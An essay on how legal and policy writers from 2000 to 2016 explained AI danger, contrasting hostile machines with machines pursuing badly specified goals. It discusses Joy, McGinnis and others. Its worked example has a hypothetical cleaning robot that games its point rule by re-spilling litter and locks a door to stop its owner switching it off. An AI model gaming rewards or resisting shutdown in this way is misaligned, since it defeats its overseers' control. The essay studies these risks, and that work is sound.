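# Malice or mistaken goals: how legal and policy writing explained the danger of AI, 2000–2016

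## Two explanations of why a machine might be dangerous

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and Alan Turing warned in 1951 that they would eventually take control (Vold and Harris, 2021, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*). For decades afterwards, film-makers explored the subject more than academics did. Between 2000 and 2016 it also reached law reviews, opinion pages and official reports, whose writers had to decide whether the danger was real and whether the law should address it.

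Legal and policy writers could explain the danger of AI in two ways. One was malice, as in *The Terminator*, where the AI would have human-like hostility or a wish to dominate. The other was a mistaken goal, which the AI would pursue competently even though it left out something people care about. This second explanation is closer to the old stories about wishes. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, compared a very capable AI to a genie that does what people asked for, which may differ from what they wish they had asked for.

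Two more terms belong with the goal account. Goal misspecification is a mismatch between the objective designers give a system and what they wanted from it. Indifference means that a system's goals give no weight to human welfare, though the system is not hostile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described indifference in a line that later authors often repeat: "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". In *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) illustrated it with people who spray ants on a kitchen worktop but seldom hate them.

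Anyone who holds the malice account, unlike the mistaken-goals account, has to explain where a machine's hostility would come from. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that it would not arise by itself. His example was a punch on the nose. A person who is hit clenches their fists before any conscious thought, because natural selection built a reflex for retaliation. Software did not evolve that way, so a young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. To decide to hit back, it would have to work out that the puncher meant harm, that the target was "the AI" and not some component of it, and that people throw fewer punches when they expect one in return. Yudkowsky argued that selfishness also came from evolution, which worked on individuals and so centred human goals on an "I". On his view, a designed mind's goals would have that centre only if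 something added it.

Someone who attributes the danger to mistaken goals need not explain where hostility comes from, but must explain why competent designers would fail to say what they want and why they could not correct the mistake in time.

### Dangers that belong to neither account

Misuse is the simplest of these cases. A person with bad intentions directs a machine that works exactly as that person wishes. The malice is the person's, and criminal law has long dealt with malicious people.

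In a malfunction, a sensor fails or a program contains a bug, and the machine does something its objective does not call for. Under the goal account, every part works but the objective is badly chosen. The word "accident" tends to obscure this difference. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for any unintended and harmful behaviour that poor design may produce, and Vold and Harris also classify unintended behaviour by a system as an accidental risk. This grouping is sensible for engineers but less useful to a lawyer, who will want to know what broke, because a machine with a badly chosen goal has no broken part.

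Competition and dependence are harder to separate from the goal account. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks to whole societies, illustrates competition with a story about a "production web". Firms adopt software that automates management. The most automated firms work faster and sell more cheaply, so the others copy them or close. Eventually the surviving firms trade mostly with one another, and they deplete farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen while people argue about when to stop them. These firms' objectives omit human welfare, so the story includes the goal account. But it adds a market that rewards the firms that hand over the most control, and fixing one firm's software would not remove that pressure. An evolutionary version of this worry describes machines as a fitter species.

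Dependence on machines can be dangerous even if the machines have no bad objective. The same work describes ants that feed on acacia trees until they can't digest anything else, and then spend their lives protecting the trees. Similarly, people who need automated systems to eat or keep warm cannot easily switch them off, even if the machines do nothing to prevent it.

### A cleaning robot that scores points

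*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* takes many of its examples from a fictional office-cleaning robot. A numerical example with a similar robot shows how mistaken goals can make a machine dangerous.

Suppose a robot is cleaning a room with ten pieces of litter on the floor. It needs one minute to pick up a piece and one minute to tip out its bin. Its designers want a clean room, and they award one point for every piece the robot collects during a sixty-minute shift. The control program searches for the sequence of actions with the highest score.

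The robot cleans the room in ten minutes and earns ten points, which leaves fifty minutes with nothing to collect. If it tips its bin onto the floor, it can collect the same ten pieces again and earn ten more points every eleven minutes. After four extra rounds, it has fifty points at minute fifty-four. It then tips the bin once more and collects for five minutes, ending the shift with fifty-five points and half the litter still on the floor.

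| Plan | Score at one point per piece collected | Litter on the floor at the end | Score at one point per piece in the bin at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once and stop | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tip out the bin and collect again | 55 | 5 | 5 |

The robot has no opinion, hostile or otherwise, of the office or the people who work there, and it has not malfunctioned. Its designers wrote a rule that rewards collecting, but they wanted a clean floor. A more capable robot would make the result worse. If it collected twice as fast, the tipping plan would earn 100 points, while a clean room would still earn ten.

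The last column of the table shows the obvious fix, which is to reward the robot for the litter in the bin at the end of the shift. Cleaning once is then the better plan. But the rule still puts no value on a vase in the robot's way. Google's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), a blog post about the same research, describes a robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If the designers score the room from camera images, the robot can cover the mess with something opaque, another of Google's examples. This kind of gaming has since appeared in working AI systems.

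Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had discussed a problem similar to the tipping robot's in a 2008 talk. A chess robot that must maximize its internal count of wins can stop playing chess and just raise the count. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) recommended writing the goal in terms of what one wants to happen in the world. This solves the chess robot's problem but not the cleaning robot's, because the cleaning robot's designers did write their rule about real litter and still described the wrong goal.

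### Power-seeking without hostility

If the owner arrives at minute thirty to switch the robot off, the tipping plan will have earned twenty-eight points. Suppose that the robot can lock the door in two minutes, and that its program can predict both the owner's arrival and the effect on the score. Locking the door leaves fifty-eight minutes for work and brings the total to fifty-three points. The robot locks the door because that plan has the higher score.

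The machine's calculation includes the owner only as an event that stops the scoring, though to an onlooker this looks like defiance. Such behaviour is instrumental power-seeking, which means seeking resources, influence or survival because they help with almost any other goal. It is the case that most resembles malice, which explains much of the confusion over what AI's critics feared.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to ask whether the robot would stop locking the door if its owner had no plan to switch it off. A robot trying only to maximise its points would leave the door open, because locking it loses two points and gains nothing, while a malicious robot would lock it despite the loss.

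In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its standard two-part form. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goal it can have, so a very capable machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one such aim, since an agent that no longer exists can do little to achieve its goal. Keeping its present goal is another, because an agent whose goal changes will stop working toward the original one.

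The vocabulary of this literature sometimes blurred the difference between malice and mistaken goals. Omohundro told his audience that a carelessly designed chess robot would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess, resisting the off switch, copying itself on to other machines and stealing resources. His reasoning began from a system whose only goal was to win at chess, but a listener who remembered only the sociopath could fairly report that he feared malicious machines. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom thought unhelpful because it suggests a psychological urge. Bostrom pointed out that people file tax returns for instrumental reasons without anyone saying they have a drive to do so.

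Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to Omohundro's argument that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its programmers defined, so the program cannot look for ways to win outside the game. This is correct about a program that chooses among legal moves, and about a cleaning robot whose program contains no actions involving doors. But Omohundro had in mind a system that chooses actions in the wider world by their effect on its goal. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will build such systems and how much of the world those systems will be able to model.

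Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, accepted indifference as the explanation but questioned how often it would lead to conflict. On his analysis, the likelihood of aggression depends on how much an AI expects to gain from fighting compared with cooperating. An AI that might lose a fight with humanity therefore has more reason to cooperate than one that is sure to win, though a grudge would make it more willing to fight anyway.

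### When the goal account was in print

The mistaken-goal explanation was available before any of the legal writing on the subject. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, set it out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science* based on a lecture from December 1959. He expected that learning machines would one day help to conduct a push-button war, and that their programmers would have to train them on war games. If the rules for victory in the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules even if the country did not survive. Wiener also described a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner by making bottles that cannot be sold. He advised people who cannot step in once a machine has started to check beforehand that its purpose is the one they want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

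Wiener gave more than one account of the danger. He also compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters, and his tales of literal-minded magic included a genie that had vowed to destroy the fisherman who freed it. A reader could find some support in the article for the idea that machines might rebel, although the war game and the bottle factory involve no rebellion.

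Yudkowsky's 2001 text popularised the term "friendly AI", meaning AI that benefits people and does not harm them. Its footnotes describe a traffic controller that starts running over pedestrians to increase speeds. It does so out of ignorance that this is bad, not fanaticism. Yudkowsky also discussed a sceptic's objection in which an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to solve a mathematical problem. He replied that an AI which fully understood human judgements about friendliness might avoid this. The Singularity Institute, a small non-profit, published the text itself, and probably few law professors came across it.

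In 2003, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described a superintelligence that turns the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. In his account, this happens because well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing its goal system. He also warned that the creators might deliberately build a machine to serve only themselves, which is closer to misuse.

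In 2008, the argument that the danger lies in mistaken goals began to appear in more conventional publications. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, argued that a system with harmless goals can still be dangerous. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press. In a passage that Bostrom later quoted, he mocks pulp magazine covers that show a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, because the artist had unknowingly given the alien human desires. Legal scholars interested in catastrophe could now find the argument about goals in a standard academic book.

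Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and reached a much larger public, helped by recommendations from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Its examples are goals that sound kind, such as making people smile, which a machine might achieve by paralysing their facial muscles into a permanent grin. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, restated much of the problem for engineers without using an intelligence explosion or the paperclip example. It lists five research problems, two of which, side effects and reward hacking, concern wrong objectives.

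A lawyer writing in 2004 had a reasonable excuse for overlooking all this, although most university libraries held Wiener's article. By 2015 the oversight was harder to excuse.

### Legal terms

Ex ante regulation applies before a product causes harm. Drug approval is the familiar example, and *TASRA* cites the US Food and Drug Administration's testing of food and drugs as a precedent for overseeing algorithms. Ex post regulation applies after the harm, chiefly through liability, in which the injured person sues and a court decides who pays.

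If the cleaning robot breaks a visitor's $500 vase, a negligence rule requires the visitor to show that somebody, perhaps the manufacturer, took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, the manufacturer would have to pay for the harm caused whether or not anyone was at fault, so its careful testing would be no defence. In product cases, many courts still require the claimant to prove a defect. This is difficult when the robot's goal was misspecified, because the robot did what its scoring rule rewarded, and the claimant would have to argue that the rule itself was the defect.

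Ex post rules are weak against existential risk because after an extinction nobody is left to sue or to pay. Liability can help only beforehand, by making developers careful about smaller accidents, and it helps less if a developer expects to go bankrupt long before it has paid the full damages.

The precautionary principle holds that when an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off preventive measures. Stronger versions place the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Applying the principle does not always mean delaying the activity. Bostrom argued in 2003 that superintelligence could protect humanity against other existential risks, such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology, and concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built it "with great care, as soon as possible".

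### What to ask of a text

Texts about AI risk often describe one danger and argue against another, so it helps to separate the danger an author describes from the danger the author attributes to other people. Misattribution means saying that an author fears malicious machines when the author gave a different reason for concern. The opinion pieces against Musk and Gates that Brundage criticized in 2015 answered the wrong argument but, on his description, did not invent a fear of malice. He complained that they dwelt on the limits of present AI and missed the point that keeping highly intelligent machines safe is hard enough to justify research now, even if such machines are decades away. Vold and Harris come closer to describing misattribution when they write that films misrepresent scholars' concerns by dwelling on conscious machines that decide to destroy humanity.

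The next step is to look at which policies the author favours or dismisses, and to ask whether the conclusion would change under the other account of the danger. A writer might dismiss fears of AI because machines will lack the human urge to dominate, an argument that the law professor John McGinnis took up in 2010. That reassurance fails if the danger comes from mistaken goals, because the cleaning robot locks the door without any urge to dominate.

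In his article, Agar grants that an AI need not be malevolent to be dangerous, but he still opposes delay. He argues that controlling AI is like extending the range of electric cars, because nobody has the solution yet but existing trends show where it will come from. His case depends on engineers learning to shape machines' goals as machines gradually become more capable of acting in the world. The argument is much the same whether the goal to avoid is hatred or making paperclips.

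Bostrom changed his advice but kept the same explanation of the danger. In 2003 he wanted superintelligence soon. By 2014, on Agar's reading, he wanted to delay human-level AI until someone had worked out how to control what comes after it.

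## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, and the first replies, 2000–2008

Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) asked scientists to give up, rather than just delay, research that he thought could end in human extinction. He meant research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule). Markoff (2000), in a news report that March, called Joy an unlikely prophet because people in the technology industry were usually optimistic about their work.

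### What Joy feared from robots

Joy dated his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and the philosopher John Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy's case does not depend on who was right. He was troubled by a long passage quoted in Kurzweil's next book about a society in which machines do everything better than people. The passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy reprinted it and wrote that he saw some merit in its reasoning, though this was hard to admit.

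Kaczynski thought such a society might let its machines make all the decisions. People would leave more and more decisions to machines because machines made better ones, until the decisions that kept everything running were too complicated for people to make and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He wrote that he was not suggesting people would hand over power on purpose or that the machines would "willfully seize power". Alternatively, a small elite might keep control of the machines and no longer need anyone else's work. The elite might then kill everyone else, persuade them to have fewer children, or look after them like domestic animals. The machines are not hostile in either scenario, although the elite may be in the second.

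Joy read this as a story about unintended consequences. He compared it to the overuse of antibiotics, which bred resistant bacteria, and the spraying of DDT, which bred resistant mosquitoes. He thought such surprises come from complex systems whose parts interact in ways that are hard to predict.

Joy found support in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared people to the marsupials of South America, almost all of which were eliminated by placental mammals from the north within a few thousand years of a land bridge joining the two Americas. Moravec thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up their prices. If a robot firm can earn $1,000 a year from a field and a farmer can earn only $300 growing food there, the firm will outbid the farmer. People who cannot afford the food from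 the remaining fields will starve, even though the firm bears them no malice. Moravec expected that taxes could support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while, and he wanted laws requiring the robot industries to be "nice". He still believed that robots would eventually succeed humanity.

Joy worried most about self-replication. A bomb explodes only once, but a robot that can copy itself may soon become many. If every robot made one copy of itself a day, a single robot would become more than a billion in thirty days. Engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines could copy themselves too. Joy repeated a warning from Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, that artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days, and he added that a laboratory accident could start this.

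A person could also cause a disaster deliberately. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies. His phrase "the further perfection of extreme evil" referred to human evil. Weapons of mass destruction had given terrible power to states, he wrote, and the new technologies would give it to "extreme individuals". Shortly before, he had recalled a novel about a molecular biologist who avenges his murdered family by releasing a plague, and had remarked how lucky it was that Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

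Joy thought that computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, and that it would then be a small step to a "robot species", meaning intelligent robots that can make evolved copies of themselves. He doubted that this would go well, because his career working on software reliability had taught him that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. The dangers he described were dependence on machines, competition with them, runaway copying and human malice. His doubt about engineers is the closest he came to the goal account, but he never described a robot competently pursuing a badly chosen goal.

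### The Borg

Some of Joy's language does suggest hostile machines. He twice mentioned the Borg, the part-robot creatures of *Star Trek*, which he said had "a strong destructive streak". The second time, he described run-amok robots that replicate or mutate to escape their creators' ethical constraints.

Neither of Joy's references to the Borg is part of his reasoning, though. He first mentioned them while wondering why years of science fiction had not worried him sooner. The second reference comes in a passage about self-replication, where robots escape their constraints by copying themselves and mutating, much as bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. He did not describe these robots as having a grievance or wanting to rule. Even his title describes a future in which people are not needed, rather than one in which they are hated. Anderson (2002), in a university philosophy newsletter,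 read him this way and summarised his worry as robots that may care little about human well-being.

### Relinquishment, inspection and an oath

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had rejected the alternatives. He thought colonising space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the colonists. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the living world, but Joy thought it might attack the living world itself.

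Joy dealt with liability in a footnote, citing David Forrest, who had written on the regulation of nanotechnology. Forrest pointed out that under strict liability no developer could bear the cost of destroying the biosphere, so in theory nobody should ever develop the technology. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation, which was "not a comforting thought". He proposed relinquishment, a very blunt form of ex ante regulation, and did not consider licensing or an agency that might approve some robots and refuse others.

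Joy modeled his proposal on arms control. The United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, because the weapons would take enormous effort to create but terrorists or hostile states could then easily copy them. Treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 extended the idea. Joy also recalled the failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear weapons work under an international agency. He thought an arms race in the new technologies was perhaps the greatest risk, because such races are very hard to stop.

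Somebody would have to check that laboratories complied, and Joy admitted that this would be harder than it had been with nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors can measure radioactivity, and they could tell military work from commercial work reasonably well. Companies were developing the new technologies to sell them, so inspectors would need to look into firms and computer networks, and firms would want new protection for their intellectual property before admitting them. Joy asked for a system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. That was an odd model, since the 1972 treaty has no inspectors. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to have the courage to report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

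These measures suit some of his dangers better than others.

| Danger | Relinquishment | Inspection | Oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group releases a plague on purpose | Fewer people learn how to make one | May find the laboratory | An insider may report the plan, but the plotters will ignore the oath |
| Something that copies itself escapes by accident | Nobody builds it | May find secret or careless work | Scientists may refuse to build it |
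| Robots outbid people for land and energy | Works only if firms give up profitable robots | Struggles to tell forbidden robots from permitted ones | Has little hold on owners and customers |
| People come to depend on machines | Would have to cover ordinary automation | Finds nothing hidden | Does not apply, because nobody knowingly does harm |

Joy's proposed measures are borrowed from arms control, so they work best against people who mean harm and are least effective against dependence on machines. Joy himself wrote that the danger accumulates through small, sensible advances, and an inspector would have no reason to object to a payroll program that saves a firm some money. The oath would also fail to prevent honest mistakes. Wiener's programmers could have sworn it in good faith and still given their war machine the wrong rules for victory.

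None of this requires robots to be hostile. Joy's policy depends much more on his low opinion of engineering. A reader who thinks engineers can learn to build safe robots has less reason to forbid the research, whatever they believe about the psychology of machines.

### Pulling the plug

Early critics tended to take Joy's warnings about biology seriously, but not his warnings about robots. A columnist for the religion website Beliefnet (2000) supported international controls on dangerous biological agents, and pointed out that if only America limited research, its scientists would move abroad. But the columnist dismissed the "killer-robot scenario", arguing that a computer stops when its owner pulls the plug. The columnist also assumed that robots "run according to program", and argued that nobody would program one with interests other than human ones.

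The columnist had noticed that the story begins with dependence, and compared it to the film *The Matrix*. But the reply about pulling the plug doesn't account for that dependence, because the people in Kaczynski's story can reach the plug but do not dare to pull it. A machine can also do the wrong thing while following its program, as the cleaning robot does when it tips out its bin.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, gave a more substantial reply in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They argued that Joy looked at technology in isolation and so missed the forces that slow it down. In the 1950s futurists had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then greatly slowed nuclear power. Genetically modified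 crops were meeting similar resistance. They had seemed unstoppable a year earlier, but now consumers were boycotting them, and the seed company Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

This directly answers Joy's claim that the world had "no brakes". The argument is stronger for technologies people fear than for ones they find convenient. People protest against crops they distrust, but in Kaczynski's story they keep choosing the machines because the machines bring better results.

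Brown and Duguid argued mainly that the worry about robots was premature. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer scientists were nowhere near building a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. They allowed that robots might seem antisocial, but not in the way of "Terminator-like fantasies" about robot armies, which Joy had not written about. Machines now learn and hold conversations, so this part of the reply has held up less well than Joy's guess of 2030.

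The following year, Brown and Duguid (2001) expanded the reply in *Don't Count Society Out* and at first read Joy more accurately. They observed that he worried less about technology in malicious hands than about technology getting out of hand altogether. Later in the same chapter, however, they wrote that he feared a robot species that might outsmart people and then "quite deliberately eliminate us". Joy had written of the small step to a robot species, but Brown and Duguid misattributed the deliberate elimination to him.

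Brown and Duguid answered that supposed fear with a poll from a robotics conference at MIT in 2000, where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people on a scale from zero to five. Their collective answer was zero. Brown and Duguid had a better argument about self-replication, which was that anything that copies itself needs suitable surroundings. Early artificial replicators would be fragile and would work only in carefully controlled conditions, so people could stop them by changing those conditions.

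They also warned that exaggerating a threat can do harm. Thomas Malthus's reasoning implied that the world's population would grow 256-fold by 2000. It grew about sixfold, but by then his argument had been used to justify repressive laws against the poor. They wanted new institutions instead of relinquishment, and cited as examples the many associations that Americans founded in the early twentieth century and the agencies that followed the atomic bomb. They did not design an institution for AI, but they did ask who is responsible when an autonomous program causes an accident, a question that lawyers later took up.

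### Who would obey a ban

Kurzweil had helped prompt Joy's worries and shared many of them. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. He argued that abandoning a whole field such as nanotechnology would drive it underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. It would also, he added, mean telling cancer patients that nobody would develop their treatments.

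Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Nanotechnologists might agree, for example, not to build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment, and might design machines that must fetch the instructions for each copy from a secure central computer, which could withhold them. He also wanted regulators, professional guidelines, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance. He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can work. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he put the damage at well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers and their networks. He granted that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, and expected a far more vigorous response to anything that did.

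Kurzweil responded to reasons Joy had actually given and never accused him of fearing malicious machines. But Kurzweil's proposals hardly address robots. He asked who could count on robots cleverer than people to stay "reliably friendly", and then turned to molecules and germs. The central computer he proposed would not restrain Joy's robot species, because a robot that can design its own successors does not need the computer's instructions.

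The philosopher Max More had taken a harder line that May in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish the Future* (2000). The institute was a think tank for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. More called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would never all agree to it, and that those who refused would include people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He therefore considered it unilateral disarmament, an objection that McGinnis took up again in 2010. More also compared Joy to Pascal, who recommended belief in God because believing requires little sacrifice and may avert an infinite loss. More replied that relinquishment would require a great sacrifice, since people would go on dying of diseases that the forbidden research might have cured, and that it had practically no chance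 of success.

The argument for disarmament is stronger when the danger is an accident than when it is an attack. If ten laboratories each have a one per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by accident in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 9.6 per cent. If nine of them stop, the chance falls to one per cent, so a ban that one laboratory ignores still removes most of that year's danger, unless that laboratory is far more careless than the others. But if the tenth laboratory is planning an attack and the other nine could develop a defence, stopping the nine leaves the attack as likely as before and nobody working on the defence. When More urged open societies to speed up their research, he was thinking of attackers. If the danger is a mistake, speeding up gives the laboratories less time to find it.

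On robots, More noted that Joy relied on Moravec, and said that in the most pessimistic, "Terminator-like" version of Moravec's future, machines might remove people as an annoyance. In the passage that Joy quoted, however, people die because they cannot pay, not because they annoy the robots. More's argument did not depend on this point. He accepted that "unfriendly AI" was a real danger that needed more thought, and he hoped that people would avoid a conflict by merging with machines, as Kurzweil predicted. He complained that Joy had never discussed this possibility, but Joy had discussed it, and thought that people who moved into machines might well lose their humanity.

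### Bringsjord's provably ethical robots

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, answered Joy over several years. In the lecture slides *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) asked how people can ensure that robots in hospitals and on battlefields will behave ethically, and gave Joy's answer as "We can't." This is a defensible summary of Joy's doubts about design, but it turns an argument about copying, competition and dependence into one about the morals of individual robots.

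Bringsjord took the danger seriously and thought that logic could remove it. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that human overseers choose an ethical code and programmers translate it into a deontic logic, a formal language for what is permitted, required and forbidden. The robot may then perform only actions it can prove are permitted. In the hospital example from the slides, one robot cares for a patient on life support and another for a stable patient who badly needs an expensive painkiller. The robots could end the life support or delay the drug. If the overseers choose a code that forbids both, the software can prove in advance that the outcome will be good. The researchers trusted proof more than testing because a robot that behaves well in every trial may still behave badly the next time.

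They offered this as a way to prevent "malicious robots taking over the world". Joy is the only writer they cited for the pessimistic view, so a reader could easily assume that he had predicted malicious robots. Their method would restrain an indifferent robot as well as a malicious one, if the code were right. But if the programmers of the cleaning robot forget to mention vases, the robot might prove that it is allowed to break one.

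Bringsjord published a fuller reply in 2008. As Simon (2020) recounts in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, Bringsjord concluded that people should fear "not robots, but what some of us may do with robots". He demonstrated the point with PERI, a laboratory robot whose program determined whether it held or dropped a ball representing the earth. In another experiment, PERI followed a theorem-proving program that worked out which action was advisable. Bringsjord argued that the robot still had no free will, because people had built that program. A random element might make the robot's actions surprising but would not give it free will.

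Joy could have accepted nearly all of this. He had reprinted a passage in which Kaczynski said he was not suggesting that machines would wilfully seize power, so Bringsjord's demonstration refutes a claim about malice that Joy had not made. Joy too feared what people might do with the technology, and Bringsjord's conclusion is close to his warning about extreme individuals. The demonstration also confuses two kinds of control. A program can determine everything a robot does without its programmers having foreseen it, as Joy had learned from years of trying to make software reliable.

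Nobody in these exchanges took up Moravec's suggestion that the law might require robot industries to be "nice". Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, proposed something similar at a 2005 symposium on machine ethics, where Bringsjord had presented an early version of his reply. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) argued that people have to accept the competitive motives that evolution gave them but can design the motives of machines. Hibbard called for a broad political movement to regulate machines' motives, so that intelligent machines would not reverse the gradual trend toward equality among people.

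## John McGinnis and the claim that fear of AI is fear of human malice, 2010

Hibbard wanted a political movement to regulate the motives of machines. John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, agreed that motives were what mattered, but he wanted the government to pay for research into them and otherwise leave AI alone. McGinnis was a professor of constitutional law at Northwestern University, and his sixteen-page essay appeared that April in the online companion to its law review. Legal scholars had written little about AI by then. The one article he singled out, from 1992, was about whether a machine could serve as a trustee.

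McGinnis thought two fears might lead governments to regulate AI: that nobody could control the machines, and that computers would make war more destructive. He called both overblown. The first, he wrote, comes from the mistaken notion that strong AI "will necessarily reflect human malevolence". By strong AI he meant a machine with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving.

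McGinnis describes what people worried about AI believe and also says that belief is false. He could be right that machines need not be malevolent but wrong about why people were worried.

McGinnis could not reassure readers, as Brown and Duguid had, by arguing that clever machines were a long way off, because he thought strong AI quite plausible. He argued that thinking does not depend on what the thinker is made of, and that computers would probably match the raw capacity of a human brain between 2025 and 2030. He also argued that software was improving, citing computers that could already beat chess champions and drive cars through city traffic. He had not changed his mind by October 2016. In a podcast that Legal Talk Network (2016) summarised, he agreed with a computer scientist that machine intelligence would one day surpass human intelligence. His calm therefore depends entirely on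 the motives he expected such machines to have. He thought that people who expect AI to gain human capabilities wrongly expect it to gain human nature as well. He called this confusion "the single greatest systemic mistake" in thinking about computer intelligence, and blamed science fiction for sustaining it.

### Whose fear it was

McGinnis's sources for the fear of uncontrollable machines were Joy's essay, a book by the British cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick and an article in *The New York Times*. He cited a second *Times* article for the fear about war.

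McGinnis gave Joy the most space. He summarized Joy as believing that people cannot ultimately control these machines, and that the risk of losing control outweighs even very large benefits. The summary does not mention malevolence. McGinnis then compared humanity, as Joy sees it, to the sorcerer's apprentice, "too weak and too ignorant to master the master machines".

In Goethe's version of that story, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot remember the word that stops it. The house floods because the broom keeps following his order, not because of any malice. People usually tell the story as a warning about careless instructions, and it belongs with Wiener's tales of magic that carries out requests literally. McGinnis had said seven pages earlier that the fear was about malevolence, but the story he chose to illustrate it fits the account based on mistaken goals.

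He also mentioned Frankenstein's monster, who does turn on his maker, but he used the monster as a symbol of the belief that scientific progress is destruction in disguise. That belief is an attitude to science and has little to do with the motives machines will have. Joy's essay supports McGinnis's claim no better. Joy mentioned the Borg twice, but otherwise he worried about dependence, competition, runaway copying and malicious people.

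Markoff's (2009) newspaper article, *The Coming Superbrain*, should have made McGinnis more careful. It used the word "malevolent" once, to describe Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, and Markoff wrote that even Skynet regards people as an irritant, "perhaps a bit like athlete's foot". Joy corrected a common reading of his *Wired* essay, telling Markoff, "I wasn't saying we would be supplanted by something". He thought a catastrophe was more likely. Markoff also quoted Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who expected the debate over whether to build such machines to lead to a global war. Markoff did suggest a fear of domination in one sentence, where he explained friendly AI as a way to keep machines "our servants or equals rather than our masters".

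The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) reported on a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The scientists generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences. The New York Times listed their examples, which included medical systems that simulate empathy and computer viruses so hard to exterminate that they had reached a "cockroach" stage of intelligence. The word likens the viruses to a pest, which people don't think of as malicious. The strongest hint of a rebellion was the caption "Servant now, master later?" under a photograph of a robot that plugs itself in to recharge.

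Warwick fits the charge best. McGinnis quoted his prediction that machines will become "the dominant life form on Earth", which describes an outcome but no motive. But in *March of the Machines*, Warwick (1997) also asked whether robots would treat people as people treat animals. His scenarios include machines that put people to work like farm animals and might even hunt them for sport. A badly chosen goal could explain the farm work, since farmers rarely hate the animals they put to work, but it is much harder to see how it would explain the hunting. Warwick also put some of the blame on people. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, an article for *Times Higher Education*, Warwick (1997) complained that humanity was bringing on the end of its own reign "at an alarming rate".

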